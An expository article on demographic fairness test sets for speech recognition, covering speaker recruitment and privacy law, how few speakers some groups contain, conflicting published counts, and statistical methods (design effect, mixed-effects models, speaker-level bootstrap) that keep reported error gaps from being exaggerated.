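Researchers can also search existing audio for people from the groups they need. This is much cheaper than recruiting, and it can reach people who would never answer an advertisement for paid recording work. For *Queer Waves*, Siegert, Marquenie and Grawunder (2025) collected German speech by LGBTQIA+ people from podcasts and YouTube, using only speakers who had identified themselves that way. However, people who talk on a podcast have agreed to be heard but not to be included in a dataset, and Siegert and colleagues discuss the legal and ethical problems this raises.

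Reusing existing recordings can also confound a speaker's group with the source of the recording. For *FaiST*, Jahan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took Asian American and African American speakers from online podcasts and interviews, choosing people who stated their identity during the conversation. Their white speakers came from VoxCeleb, which consists of short clips from YouTube interviews with celebrities (*SVEva Fair*, 2021). The labels for the white speakers came from online information about them.

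Jahan and colleagues found racial bias in all 18 speech recognition systems they tested. Some of the measured gap could come from the recordings. Podcast guests and celebrities may differ in their microphones, background noise, topics, and practice at speaking in public. People who mention their ethnicity in an interview may also be talking about their community and background, using more names and dialect words than a film star promoting a film. These differences could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, and more data is needed to tell which. Adding African American celebrities from VoxCeleb could test whether the gap persists among speakers from the same source.

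The 2020 study of commercial systems had a milder version of the same problem because its Black and white speakers came from separate but similar sets of interviews. Herron and colleagues point out that paid collections can avoid it by recording everyone under the same conditions, while test sets compiled from varied sources cannot.

### The cost of finding rare speakers

Each extra demographic requirement makes suitable speakers harder to find. Suppose a company wants to recruit ten Asian women over 55 from a pool of contacts that is 5% Asian, half women and 15% over 55. If these traits are independent, about one person in 270 qualifies, so the company has to contact about 2,700 people, even if everyone who qualifies agrees to take part. If the same pool is 60% white, the company would need to contact only about 220 people to recruit ten white women over 55.

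Sekkat and colleagues say they used only a few dialectal regions partly because more regions could have slowed the collection or made the group sizes more uneven. They add that extra criteria make it harder to find enough speakers. Their company paid speakers $15 to $40 an hour, and the average speaker recorded about ten minutes of audio, so finding an extra speaker from a rare group probably costs more than paying one.

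Payments to speakers can add up when each person records a lot. The Speech Accessibility Project collects recordings from people whose disabilities affect their speech. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads it with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *Voice recognition project recruiting adults with cerebral palsy* (2024), the project offered each participant $180 for 600 recordings. At that rate, paying 30 speakers in each of 80 combined groups would cost $432,000, not including transcription.

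Missing groups are hard to add later. The second round of Sonos recruitment, for white and African American speakers, had about equal numbers of men and women, but people aged 55 and over supplied 31% of one group's recordings and 12% of the other's. The team had also wanted children, but recruiting them was so difficult that it relaxed the requirement and ended up with none.

### Children

Adults can sign up for themselves, but the company that recruited speakers for Sonos had to reach children through their parents. The parents helped with the recordings and received the payment. The company's privacy policy also requires a parent's consent before it processes the personal data of anyone under 16. Children recorded 96 scripts each on average, half as many as most adults. Sekkat and colleagues say this is because children were difficult to hire.

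The team made up for this in the first round by recruiting more children. The Sonos dataset has 328 speakers aged 9 to 16, and in the test portion they outnumber every other age band. For comparing age groups, many children with few recordings each are more useful than a few children with many. Other teams leave children out. Meyer and colleagues removed 22 recordings of children's speech from the Artie Bias Corpus because of privacy concerns, and Fair-Speech includes only speakers aged 18 and over.

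### Privacy law and consent

Fair-Speech excludes people in Illinois, Texas and Washington, which together have about 15% of the US population. Meta's page for the dataset gives no reason, but privacy law is very likely the cause. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, lists these same three states as having laws on the collection, use and storage of biometric data, meaning physical characteristics that can identify a person. The Illinois law covers voiceprints, which are measurements that identify someone by their voice. The Speech Accessibility Project, whose university is in Illinois, says it cannot recruit in these states "because of their state privacy laws", and it was still turning away their residents in May 2026 (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026).

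It is debatable whether an ordinary recording of someone asking for a song counts as biometric data, but companies have reason to be cautious. Libin, Rice and colleagues (2025) report in the same legal guide that courts have handled more than 2,000 cases under the Illinois law, some of them about voice recognition. According to the guide, some cases ended in "ruinous" damages before the state amended the law in 2024. Texas has sued online platforms under its own law and reached settlements with them.

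Meta has not always avoided these states. Facebook's *Casual Conversations dataset* page lists Houston among the five cities where the company found participants for the 2021 dataset. Texas already had its biometric law at the time. Texas sued Meta over facial recognition in 2022, the year before Meta released Fair-Speech, and the lawsuit may explain why Meta became more careful.

Excluding a state changes who is in a group, even if the vendor keeps the group the same size by recruiting elsewhere. The Hispanic speakers in Fair-Speech include no residents of Texas, which has one of the largest Mexican American populations in the country, and the Black speakers include nobody living in Chicago or Houston.

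Europe has stricter rules on recording ethnicity. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's 2024 AI Act added a narrow exception for developers who need such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies measuring diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race. A French dataset that asked speakers to choose from seven ethnic groups, as Fair-Speech did, would therefore face legal obstacles that an American one doesn't.

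Sekkat and colleagues worked in France and recorded people living in the United States. They say their collection complies with the GDPR, but they do not give European law as the reason for leaving ethnicity out of the first round. They mention only limits on what researchers can ask participants when working through outside companies.

People may also decline to join, or to give a label, because the label is sensitive. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) points out that transgender and non-binary speakers "out" themselves by stating their gender, which other speakers don't have to worry about. An anonymous speaker number gives limited protection, since friends and colleagues can recognise a voice. The risk is greatest in the smallest groups. If a test set has only one non-binary speaker aged 46 to 65, a listener can find all of that person's recordings by looking up those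 labels, while a woman aged 31 to 45 shares her labels with many others. People in small groups therefore have more reason to stay away, which helps keep those groups small.

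## How many speakers and utterances does each group have?

Recruitment left all three test sets with some very small groups. Fair-Speech has 180 Black speakers, for example, but only 17 Middle Eastern or North African ones. Veliche and colleagues publish the number of speakers and utterances for each label:

| Fair-Speech | Speakers | Utterances |
|---|---|---|
| **Age** | | |
| 18–22 | 84 | 3,846 |
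| 23–30 | 95 | 4,168 |
| 31–45 | 285 | 12,770 |
| 46–65 | 129 | 5,687 |
| **Gender** | | |
| Female | 321 | 14,422 |
| Male | 272 | 12,049 |
| **Ethnicity** | | |
| Black or African American | 180 | 7,807 |
| White | 124 | 5,646 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 105 | 4,632 |
| Asian, South Asian or Asian American | 82 | 3,854 |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 63 | 2,814 |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 22 | 969 |
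| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 749 |
| **Income** | | |
| Up to $50,000 | 335 | 14,780 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 217 | 9,824 |
| Above $100,000 | 41 | 1,867 |
| **First language** | | |
| English (L1) | 482 | 21,528 |
| Another language (L2) | 111 | 4,943 |

The groups under each heading add up to 593 speakers and 26,471 utterances.

The utterance counts make small groups look larger than they are. The 749 utterances from Middle Eastern or North African speakers come from only 17 people and, at the average length of 7.36 seconds, total about an hour and a half of speech. Every group averages between 43 and 47 utterances per speaker, so the speaker and utterance columns give nearly the same proportions.

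The 111 L2 speakers have several different first languages, but Veliche and colleagues don't publish the number of speakers for each. If the two most common, Spanish and Mandarin, account for more than half of the L2 speakers, at most 55 people have any other first language. Participants also reported their accent, according to Meta's web page for the release, *Speech Fairness Dataset* (2023), but Veliche and colleagues give no counts by accent or education.

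### Sonos

The first two columns below come from Sekkat and colleagues and cover the 572 speakers in the Sonos test portion. The third is calculated from them.

| Sonos test portion | Speakers | Utterances | Utterances per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialectal region** | | | |
| Mid-Atlantic | 111 | 18,550 | 167 |
| Southern | 97 | 15,546 | 160 |
| Western | 87 | 13,849 | 159 |
| Inland North | 73 | 12,435 | 170 |
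| Midland | 73 | 12,554 | 172 |
| LatinX | 56 | 9,408 | 168 |
| New England | 43 | 6,934 | 161 |
| Asian | 32 | 5,228 | 163 |
| **Age** | | | |
| 9–16 | 164 | 15,788 | 96 |
| 17–28 | 129 | 25,414 | 197 |
| 29–41 | 149 | 28,920 | 194 |
| 42–54 | 74 | 14,528 | 196 |
| 55–100 | 56 | 9,854 | 176 |
| **Gender** | | | |
| Female | 336 | 55,988 | 167 |
| Male | 236 | 38,516 | 163 |

These totals include the 98 speakers with an ethnicity label, who recorded 14,626 utterances, split almost evenly between the white and African American groups.

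The 9–16 age band has about as many utterances as the 42–54 band but more than twice as many speakers. Children make up 29% of the speakers and 17% of the utterances. Sekkat and colleagues publish both counts, but the chart of group sizes in the main text shows utterances, and the matching chart of speakers is in an appendix.

The development portion, which developers use to check a model during training, has 38 speakers, none of them Asian or LatinX. Sekkat and colleagues used it to choose the best version of their own speech recogniser, so they couldn't see how any candidate handled non-native speakers. The system they chose worked worst for the Asian and LatinX groups, and the development portion could not have shown whether another version would have done better.

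### Casual Conversations

Liu and colleagues measure the groups in Casual Conversations in hours of speech and give no number of speakers for any of them:

| Gender | Hours | Age | Hours | Skin type | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 312 | 18–30 | 198 | I | 22 |
| Male | 249 | 31–45 | 188 | II | 160 |
| Other | 0.2 | 46–85 | 174 | III | 135 |
| | | | | IV | 49 |
| | | | | V | 89 |
| | | | | VI | 118 |

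The skin types add up to 573 hours, but the genders add up to 561 and the age bands to 560. The missing 12 or 13 hours probably come from participants without a gender or age label.

These hours give only a rough estimate of the number of speakers. Dividing 573 hours among the 3,011 participants gives about 11 minutes each, so the 22 hours for skin type I would come from about 115 people. That is the smallest skin-type group in Casual Conversations, but it has more speakers than the Native American group in Fair-Speech. If people with skin type I talked for longer than average, there are fewer of them. The estimate is wrong for the "other" gender, whose 0.2 hours would come from about one person, although roughly three people chose that label.

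### What happens when labels are combined

A developer may want to know how well a system works for older Hispanic women, not only for women or for Hispanic speakers, but each added label divides the speakers into smaller groups. Fair-Speech has 336 possible combinations of labels and averages fewer than two speakers for each. The table below uses the published counts to estimate how quickly three of its ethnic groups shrink as labels are added. The estimates assume that gender, age and income are distributed the same way within every ethnic group.

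| | All | Women | Women aged 46–65 | Women aged 46–65 earning over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 180 | 97 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Hispanic | 63 | 34 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 9 | 2 | 0.1 |

The real numbers differ because the labels are not independent. Veliche and colleagues point out that men supplied many more of the Black speakers' utterances than women did, so there are probably fewer than 97 Black women. Women supplied more of the Asian speakers' utterances. Both comparisons come from a bar chart of each group's utterances by gender. Veliche and colleagues don't publish figures for the bars or combine any other pair of labels, such as ethnicity and age.

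Sonos has fewer labels and more recordings, but its 80 combinations of gender, age and region still average only about seven test speakers each. The average falls to about six without the 98 people recruited in the second round, who were all adults from the six American regions.

The average hides large differences. Sekkat and colleagues give the age mix of each region as percentages of its recordings, and it is possible to estimate the number of people from these. Children supplied 23% of the Asian group's 5,228 recordings, for example, which is about 1,200. Since children recorded 96 each on average, that makes about 12 children. The same calculation for every region and age band gives these estimates:

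| Estimated speakers | 9–16 | 17–28 | 29–41 | 42–54 | 55–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic | 33 | 22 | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| Southern | 27 | 18 | 27 | 12 | 10 |
| Western | 27 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 7 |
| Inland North | 13 | 15 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| Midland | 21 | 17 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| LatinX | 16 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| New England | 14 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Asian | 12 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The estimates for each region add up to within three of its published total, so they can't be far off. Splitting the estimates by gender halves most of them again. There are about two Asian speakers aged 42 or over, so at least two of the four combined groups for older Asian men and women must be empty.

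The 98 speakers with ethnicity labels are spread even more thinly, because two ethnic groups, two genders, four adult age bands and six regions make 96 combinations.

Sekkat and colleagues report an age pattern specific to the non-native groups. Their system recognized older speakers more accurately than younger ones across the six American regions, but did the reverse for Asian and LatinX speakers. The pattern is plausible, since people who move to a country as children usually end up with a weaker accent than people who move as adults. But the data include only about two Asian speakers over 41 and about six LatinX speakers of the same ages. If one of the two older Asian speakers had a cold or spoke slowly, that could account for the Asian result. A difference between Asian teenagers and Asian people in their thirties would be better supported, with about 10 speakers per age band. The evidence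 for the pattern is a chart, and the paper's regression models have no term that would let the effect of age differ by region.

Sekkat and colleagues warn readers about groups with little data by printing in bold any age band or gender that supplies less than 10% of a region's recordings. Because the threshold is a percentage, it misses small groups in small regions. The Western 55–100 band, with about seven people, is in bold because it supplies 9% of the Western recordings. The Asian 29–41 band has about nine people but supplies 35% of the Asian recordings, so it gets no warning. A minimum number of speakers would treat the two bands alike.

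### Groups removed before publication

Some groups don't appear in the counts. Veliche and colleagues left people over 65 and non-binary speakers out of Fair-Speech because they had too few of them, but they don't say how many the vendor found.

Withholding an error rate based on three people is reasonable, because readers might quote it without the warning and people in tiny groups are easier to identify. But Veliche and colleagues could still have published the number of speakers they removed, so that the next team would know how hard these speakers are to recruit. Removing people also shrinks the other groups they belong to. For example, a 70-year-old Hispanic man would have been one more Hispanic speaker in a group of 63.

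Liu and colleagues kept the "other" gender in Casual Conversations and reported its error rate, which was 21.6% for their most accurate model of 2021, compared with 9.9% for men and 7.5% for women. The same table shows that the group has 0.2 hours of speech, and their figure for the gender gap compares only women and men. Careful readers can therefore discount the 21.6%, but anyone who sees only the row of error rates can't. Nobody in the dataset's standard test portion has the "other" label, so researchers who use only that portion get no result for the group.

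Quality checks can also remove speakers unevenly across groups. Sonos lost about 40 recruits to these checks, and Sekkat and colleagues don't say which groups the recruits were from. The loss would hardly matter if it were spread across the whole dataset, but it would matter a good deal if ten of the recruits were Asian.

### Counts that disagree

The published numbers sometimes conflict, even within one paper. Veliche and colleagues' table gives 41 speakers who earn over $100,000, but their text gives 50. The table is almost certainly right, because the three income bands add up to 593 only if this one has 41. The band's 1,867 utterances would also average 46 per speaker with 41 people, but 37 with 50, well below every other group. The text also gives the Middle Eastern or North African share as 2.4%, while the 749 utterances in the table are 2.8% of the total.

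These may be left over from an earlier version of the data. Meta's page, from July 2023, lists 595 speakers and 27,055 utterances, which is two speakers and 584 utterances more than the paper. Two average speakers would account for only about 90 of the extra utterances, so most of them probably came from people who are still in the dataset. Researchers who quote a result on Fair-Speech therefore need to say which version they used.

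Sekkat and colleagues report 1,038 speakers in their abstract and 1,039 in their conclusion, and they give the number of recordings as both 170,413 and 170,737. The training, development and test portions add up to the lower figures. A difference of one speaker in a thousand doesn't affect any result. The disagreement over whether the white or the African American group has 50 speakers matters more, because someone may have swapped the two column headings in the appendix. If so, the age and region figures for the two groups are also swapped, including the one that shows which group has more people over 55.

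Liu and colleagues give three totals for the hours of video in Casual Conversations. Transcribers worked through 846 hours, and removing the interviewers and silent clips left 573. The text says the complete set that the models transcribed was 281 hours, but the results table lists 573.

The Fair-Speech and Sonos files include speakers' labels, so anyone who downloads them can answer most of these questions and get counts for combined groups too. Most people who decide whether to believe a reported gap read only the paper, so they can't check these things.

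### What documentation usually includes

Fairness test sets are better documented than most speech data. In *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) checked the documentation of nine voice datasets against a list of 41 items. All nine included the total number of hours. Eight had information on speakers' gender, two on accent, and one on nationality or age. None had speakers' education or language background. Reid and Williams chose this small sample to cover a variety of purposes, so the proportions may not hold for speech data in general.

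One of their interviewees had used a popular dataset for some time before hearing that all the voices were North American. The paper about the dataset said so, but the interviewee hadn't known to look there. Others said they listened to samples because the documentation left out what they needed, but this isn't practical with thousands of hours of audio. Listeners also can't tell how many speakers there are unless they recognise the same voice across recordings.

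Reid and Williams describe two templates for documenting datasets. Bender and Friedman's data statements (2018) cover the demographics of the speakers and annotators, and the datasheets of Gebru and colleagues (2021) cover a dataset's purpose, its sources of error, and how its makers collected and labelled it. The augmented datasheets of 2023 adapt datasheets to speech and include one question about hours, speakers and words. Dataset makers can describe speakers' demographics in general terms or as percentages of recordings, but neither shows how many people are in a group. A short table of the number of speakers for each label, and for each pair of labels, would be more useful for planning a fairness test.

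Reid and Williams note that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and AI models, displays a datasheet for each dataset but doesn't require one, and that many are blank. They suggest that platforms could require complete documentation before an upload, and journals before publication. They also suggest using software to guess speakers' gender, age and accent where the labels are missing, though they acknowledge that guesses would be less accurate. This is risky for fairness testing because the software may make most of its mistakes on the same speakers as the speech recogniser.

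### Accent sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced 11 sets of accented English in May, supplied by the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. Hugging Face keeps the recordings private so that developers can't tune their systems to them. In total, the sets contain 16.0 hours of American English, 8.4 of British, 2.4 of Indian, 1.5 of Canadian and 1.4 of Australian.

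The announcement doesn't give the number of speakers in any of the sets. It gives the percentages of men and women for nine of them, but doesn't specify whether these are percentages of speakers or of recording time. For example, the scripted Indian English set lasts 61 minutes and is 49% male and 51% female. If those are shares of speakers, the set has at least 35 people, the smallest number that can produce those percentages after rounding. If they are shares of time, the set could be six people reading for about ten minutes each. Users can't look for signs of a problem in each set's scores either, because Hugging Face publishes only averages over several sets, such as all the non-American ones together, to stop developers from targeting a particular accent or supplier.

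*The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes Monsoon, the leaderboard's test sets for Indian English and Hindi, which have 4,888 speakers between them. The makers preferred many speakers from many places to long recordings from a few, and they labelled each recording with the speaker's region, age, gender, education and occupation, and the phone they used. The speakers come from hundreds of Indian districts, so a comparison between single districts would have few people in each. If there were 200 districts, each would have about 24 speakers on average, for the two languages combined. In November 2026 the leaderboard also added Egyptian and Nigerian English (Bezzam 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

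## Why can more recordings not make up for few speakers?

The 749 utterances from Middle Eastern or North African speakers in Fair-Speech come from 17 people, about 44 each. One person's recordings share a voice and an accent, and usually a phone and a room. If a system makes many errors on the first recording, it will probably make many on the others. A tester therefore learns less about the group from a second recording of the same person than from a recording of someone new, and very little from the 44th.

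Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample several patients from each doctor's practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a practice are identical. Measuring more than one of them would then bring no advantage, and the effective sample size would be the number of practices. In a speech test, speakers correspond to practices and utterances to patients.

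### The design effect

The design effect measures how much information the overlap costs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for students taught in the same seminar groups, and it carries over directly to speakers:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of utterances per speaker, or the average if that number varies, and $\rho$ (rho) is the share of the variation in utterances' error rates that comes from differences between speakers. If $\rho$ is 0, all speakers are equally easy to transcribe, and another utterance from the same person adds as much information as one from a new speaker. If $\rho$ is 1, all of a person's utterances have the same error rate, so recording more than one adds no information. Dividing the number of utterances by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many utterances, each from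 a different person, would estimate the group's error rate equally well.

Nobody has published $\rho$ for the 17 speakers, so the values here are illustrative. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 43 × 0.1, or 5.3, and the 749 utterances are equivalent to about 140 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 13.9 and they are equivalent to about 54.

Recording the same people for longer barely helps. To see why, write $\sigma_u^2$ for the variance of utterances' error rates and $n$ for the number of speakers. The variance of the group's average is then

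$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_u^2}{nm}$$

The second term comes from the ups and downs within each person's recordings, and it shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. The first comes from differences between people, and only more speakers can reduce it. For 17 speakers, the effective number of utterances is:

| Utterances per speaker | Total utterances | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 |
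|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 61 | 39 |
| 20 | 340 | 117 | 51 |
| 44 | 748 | 141 | 54 |
| 200 | 3,400 | 163 | 56 |
| no limit | no limit | 170 | 57 |

Going from 44 to 200 recordings per speaker would mean collecting 2,650 more utterances to gain the equivalent of about 20 independent ones when $\rho$ is 0.1, and about 2 when it is 0.3. Another 17 speakers with 44 recordings each would double the effective number of utterances. Herron and colleagues likewise point out that the observed spread between speakers is the true spread plus noise, and that recording more from each person reduces only the noise.

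The formula also changes which groups count as well covered. In the Sonos test portion, the 9–16 and 42–54 age bands have similar numbers of utterances, but the younger band has more than twice as many speakers. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the younger band's recordings are equivalent to about 1,500 independent utterances and the older band's to about 710.

### A simulation in which there is no gap

More seriously, an analysis that ignores the overlap will find gaps that don't exist. Liu, Veliche and Peng showed this in 2021 with simulated data. They created two groups of speakers with the same true error rate, about 5%, and gave each group 5,000 ten-word utterances. Each speaker also had a randomly drawn error level that applied to all of that speaker's utterances. They then tested for a gap in the usual way, dividing one group's word error rate by the other's and computing a 95% confidence interval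 for the ratio as if the utterances were independent. They declared a gap if the interval excluded 1.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each of four settings. A sound method should declare a false gap about 5% of the time.

| Speakers per group | Utterances per speaker | Spread between speakers | False gaps, usual method | False gaps, speakers modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
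| 500 | 10 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

The spread is the standard deviation of speakers' personal error rates on a logarithmic scale. A spread of 0.4 means that about two-thirds of speakers have error rates between 3.4% and 7.5%, which isn't an extraordinary range for real people. Yet with 100 speakers per group, the usual method found a false gap in 42.6% of the runs. All four settings have the same number of utterances, so checking only that number would show no difference between the first row and the last.

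The design effect accounts for these results quite well. In the last row, $\rho$ is only about 0.09, but with 50 utterances per speaker the design effect is 5.2. The true uncertainty is then more than twice the usual method's estimate, and the predicted rate of false gaps is about 39%. Even a small $\rho$ can cause a large error because the formula multiplies it by the number of recordings per person. Longer recording sessions therefore make the error worse if the analysis ignores speakers.

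### A model with a personal level for each speaker

The last column of the table comes from a mixed-effects Poisson model, which Liu, Veliche and Peng proposed for measuring fairness in speech recognition. A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates the difference between groups while letting each speaker have a personal error level. For utterance $j$ of speaker $i$, the model is

$$r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

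$$C_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij})$$

$$\lambda_{ij} = N_{ij} \times e^{\mu_{f(i)}} \times e^{r_i} \times e^{\theta^{T} x_{ij}}$$

- $C_{ij}$ is the number of word errors in the utterance. The Poisson distribution describes counts with no upper limit, which suits word errors because added words can push the count above the number of words spoken.
- $\lambda_{ij}$ is the number of errors the model expects in that utterance.
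- $N_{ij}$ is the number of words spoken. Multiplying by it means that an utterance twice as long should have twice as many errors, other things being equal.
- $f(i)$ is the speaker's group, and $\mu_{f(i)}$ is that group's error level. This is the quantity a fairness test is after.
- $r_i$ is the speaker's personal level, above or below the group's. The same $r_i$ applies to all of that person's utterances, which is how the model represents what they share.
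- $\sigma$ is the spread of the personal levels. The model estimates it from the data.
- $x_{ij}$ stands for anything else worth allowing for, such as the speaker's age or the content of the sentence, and $\theta$ holds the weights of these factors.

The levels are on a logarithmic scale, so their effects multiply. Suppose a group's level corresponds to a 5% error rate and a speaker has a personal level of 0.4. Under the model, the expected number of errors in ten words is 0.5 for a typical member of the group and 0.5 × $e^{0.4}$, or about 0.75, for this speaker. The gap between men and women is also a ratio, $e^{\mu_{\text{men}} - \mu_{\text{women}}}$, and a value of 1.2 means a typical man has 20% more errors than a typical woman.

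Liu, Veliche and Peng explain that the group's level is a fixed effect because researchers care about men and women in general, while the personal level is a random effect because the 20 men in a test set are only a sample of the men who could have been in it. If $\sigma$ is large, a different sample could easily have given a different answer, so the model widens the confidence interval.

### Men do better on one half of LibriSpeech and women on the other

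Liu, Veliche and Peng also applied both methods to real recordings. They trained a speech recogniser on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and compared the error rates of men and women on its two test portions. A ratio below 1 means men had the lower error rate.

| Test portion | Speakers (men) | Utterances | Ratio, usual method | Ratio, speakers modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test-clean | 40 (20) | 2,620 | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
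| test-other | 33 (16) | 2,939 | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |

By the usual method, the system was significantly better for men on test-clean and for women on test-other. When the model accounts for differences between speakers, the ratios hardly change but the intervals become much wider, and neither result is significant. Liu, Veliche and Peng conclude that the two test sets have too few speakers to support any conclusion about gender, and that a sounder answer needs utterances from more people.

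A third dataset, of 17,783 voice commands from 95 speakers, showed no significant gap. The usual method gave an interval of 0.99 to 1.20, which only just includes 1, the value for no gap. Modelling speakers widened the interval to 0.78 to 1.72.

If the design effect explains all the extra width in these pairs of intervals, $\rho$ was about 0.06 for test-clean, 0.09 for the voice commands and 0.15 for test-other. These rough estimates come from published intervals for 2021 systems, but they suggest that 0.1 is a more realistic guess than 0.3 for recordings like these.

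In *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026), Zhe Liu, the first of the three researchers, repeated the experiment with a newer kind of system, Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 language model that accepts sound as well as text. Men had 28% fewer errors than women on test-clean and 16% more on test-other. Both differences were significant until the analysis included speakers. The ratios of men's errors to women's were then 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) and 1.13 (0.88 to 1.45).

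The reversal is real for these 73 people, but its appearance in two very different systems doesn't show that it would hold for other speakers, because both systems transcribed the same readers. Some of the men in test-clean may be easy to transcribe, and testing more systems on a dataset doesn't add any speakers to it. The same caution applies to a larger comparison. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in Fair-Speech with all nine systems tested. All nine results come from the same 180 Black speakers, although 180 is a lot by the standards of these datasets.

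Liu goes too far in the other direction by concluding that the gaps come largely from individual speakers and differences in the text "rather than gender itself". An interval from 0.60 to 1.01 is compatible both with no gap and with men having 40% fewer errors, so the non-significant result from 40 speakers is inconclusive.

The statistical model needs a speaker identifier for each recording. Liu also compared men and women on AIR-Bench-Chat, a set of spoken questions, but couldn't include speakers in the analysis because the dataset has no speaker identifiers. Researchers can't calculate the correct uncertainty for a test set that lacks them.

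### Resampling whole speakers

A second method, the bootstrap, needs no regression. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the existing data and measuring how much the result varies. If researchers draw individual utterances, each new sample contains recordings from nearly all the same people, so the result looks steadier than it is. If they draw whole speakers, some people drop out of a sample and others appear two or three times, so the result varies roughly as much as it would with different recruits.

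Liu, Zhang and colleagues used this method for Casual Conversations in 2021. To compare women with men, they:

1. drew as many women at random as there were in the dataset, allowing repeats, and did the same for men;
2. calculated each group's word error rate from all the recordings of the people drawn;
3. divided one rate by the other and subtracted 1, so that 0 meant no gap;
4. repeated this about 1,000 times, sorted the results, and took the 25th and the 975th as the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

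A gap counted as significant if the interval excluded 0. The gap between men and women was significant for all four systems, with women having the lower error rates. Allowing for speakers doesn't make every gap disappear, and with around 3,000 people in the dataset, a moderate difference can still be significant. The gaps between skin types were less consistent. The system trained on audiobooks had the largest number of significant gaps, and the systems trained on social media videos had the fewest.

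Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30, as if from 100 speakers. With a strong correlation within blocks (0.4), the 95% interval from resampling individual utterances contained the true value only 41% of the time, while the interval from resampling blocks contained it 96% of the time. On two sets of real conversations and meetings, resampling blocks gave intervals about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as resampling utterances did.

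Those real tests compared two versions of a system on the same speakers, so some of each speaker's difficulty cancelled out. A comparison between groups has different speakers on each side, so none of that difficulty cancels and the correction should usually be larger.

*How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) calls resampling whole speakers "standard practice for confidence intervals in speech-system evaluation", but many researchers still resample utterances. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) uses 10,000 samples of utterances and warns that with few test speakers the intervals mainly describe uncertainty about which utterances were sampled. Drawing 10,000 samples instead of 1,000 makes the calculation more exact, but it adds no information about speakers who weren't recorded.

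Resampling speakers doesn't work well when there are very few of them. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) tested whether giving a system background information improved its transcripts of oral-history tapes from eight interviewees. Resampling tape sides gave an interval from −1.1 to +1.0 percentage points. Resampling interviewees gave a narrower interval, −0.1 to +1.0, although it should normally be wider. The paper warns against reading this as stronger evidence. With eight people, including or leaving out one unusual person can decide the result, and few distinct samples are possible.

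The result can also depend on how much weight each speaker gets. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) compared two ways of adapting a system to people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or hard to control. In one dataset of six speakers, five did better with the first method and the sixth did better with the second, by 1.12 percentage points. When the researchers pooled all the text, the first method was significantly better, partly because the sixth speaker had said little. When they counted each speaker equally, the difference was no longer significant. Resampling whole speakers corrects the estimate of uncertainty, but people who said more can still dominate a pooled error rate.

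### The dispute over the Sonos results

Sekkat and colleagues took the opposite approach with the Sonos dataset. They scored each request as exactly right or not and ran regressions that treated every recording as independent. They state this assumption and defend it on the grounds of clarity, writing that including speakers in the regressions would make the method more complex "without bringing massive improvements". They don't report regressions that include speakers, but they have published their data and code, so other researchers could test this.

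They compared each of the six American regions with the Asian group, which had the worst results, and every p-value was below $10^{-89}$. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were the same. The Asian group's 5,228 recordings came from only 32 people.

Comparing people could not give such a small p-value. There are 32 Asian speakers and 43 from New England, the smallest American region, and roughly $10^{21}$ ways of choosing 32 people from the combined 75. A test that shuffled the labels among them could therefore never give a p-value much below $10^{-21}$, even if every Asian speaker had worse results than every New Englander. The remaining 68 zeros come from treating one person's 163 recordings as if they came from 163 people.

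The regional gap very likely exists. A p-value of $10^{-89}$ corresponds to a difference of about 20 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate). If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect for these groups is about 17, which multiplies the standard error by about 4. The difference would still be almost five standard errors, with a p-value of about one in a million. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the p-value would be close to 0.004. For this result, Sekkat and colleagues could fairly say that modelling speakers wouldn't change the conclusion.

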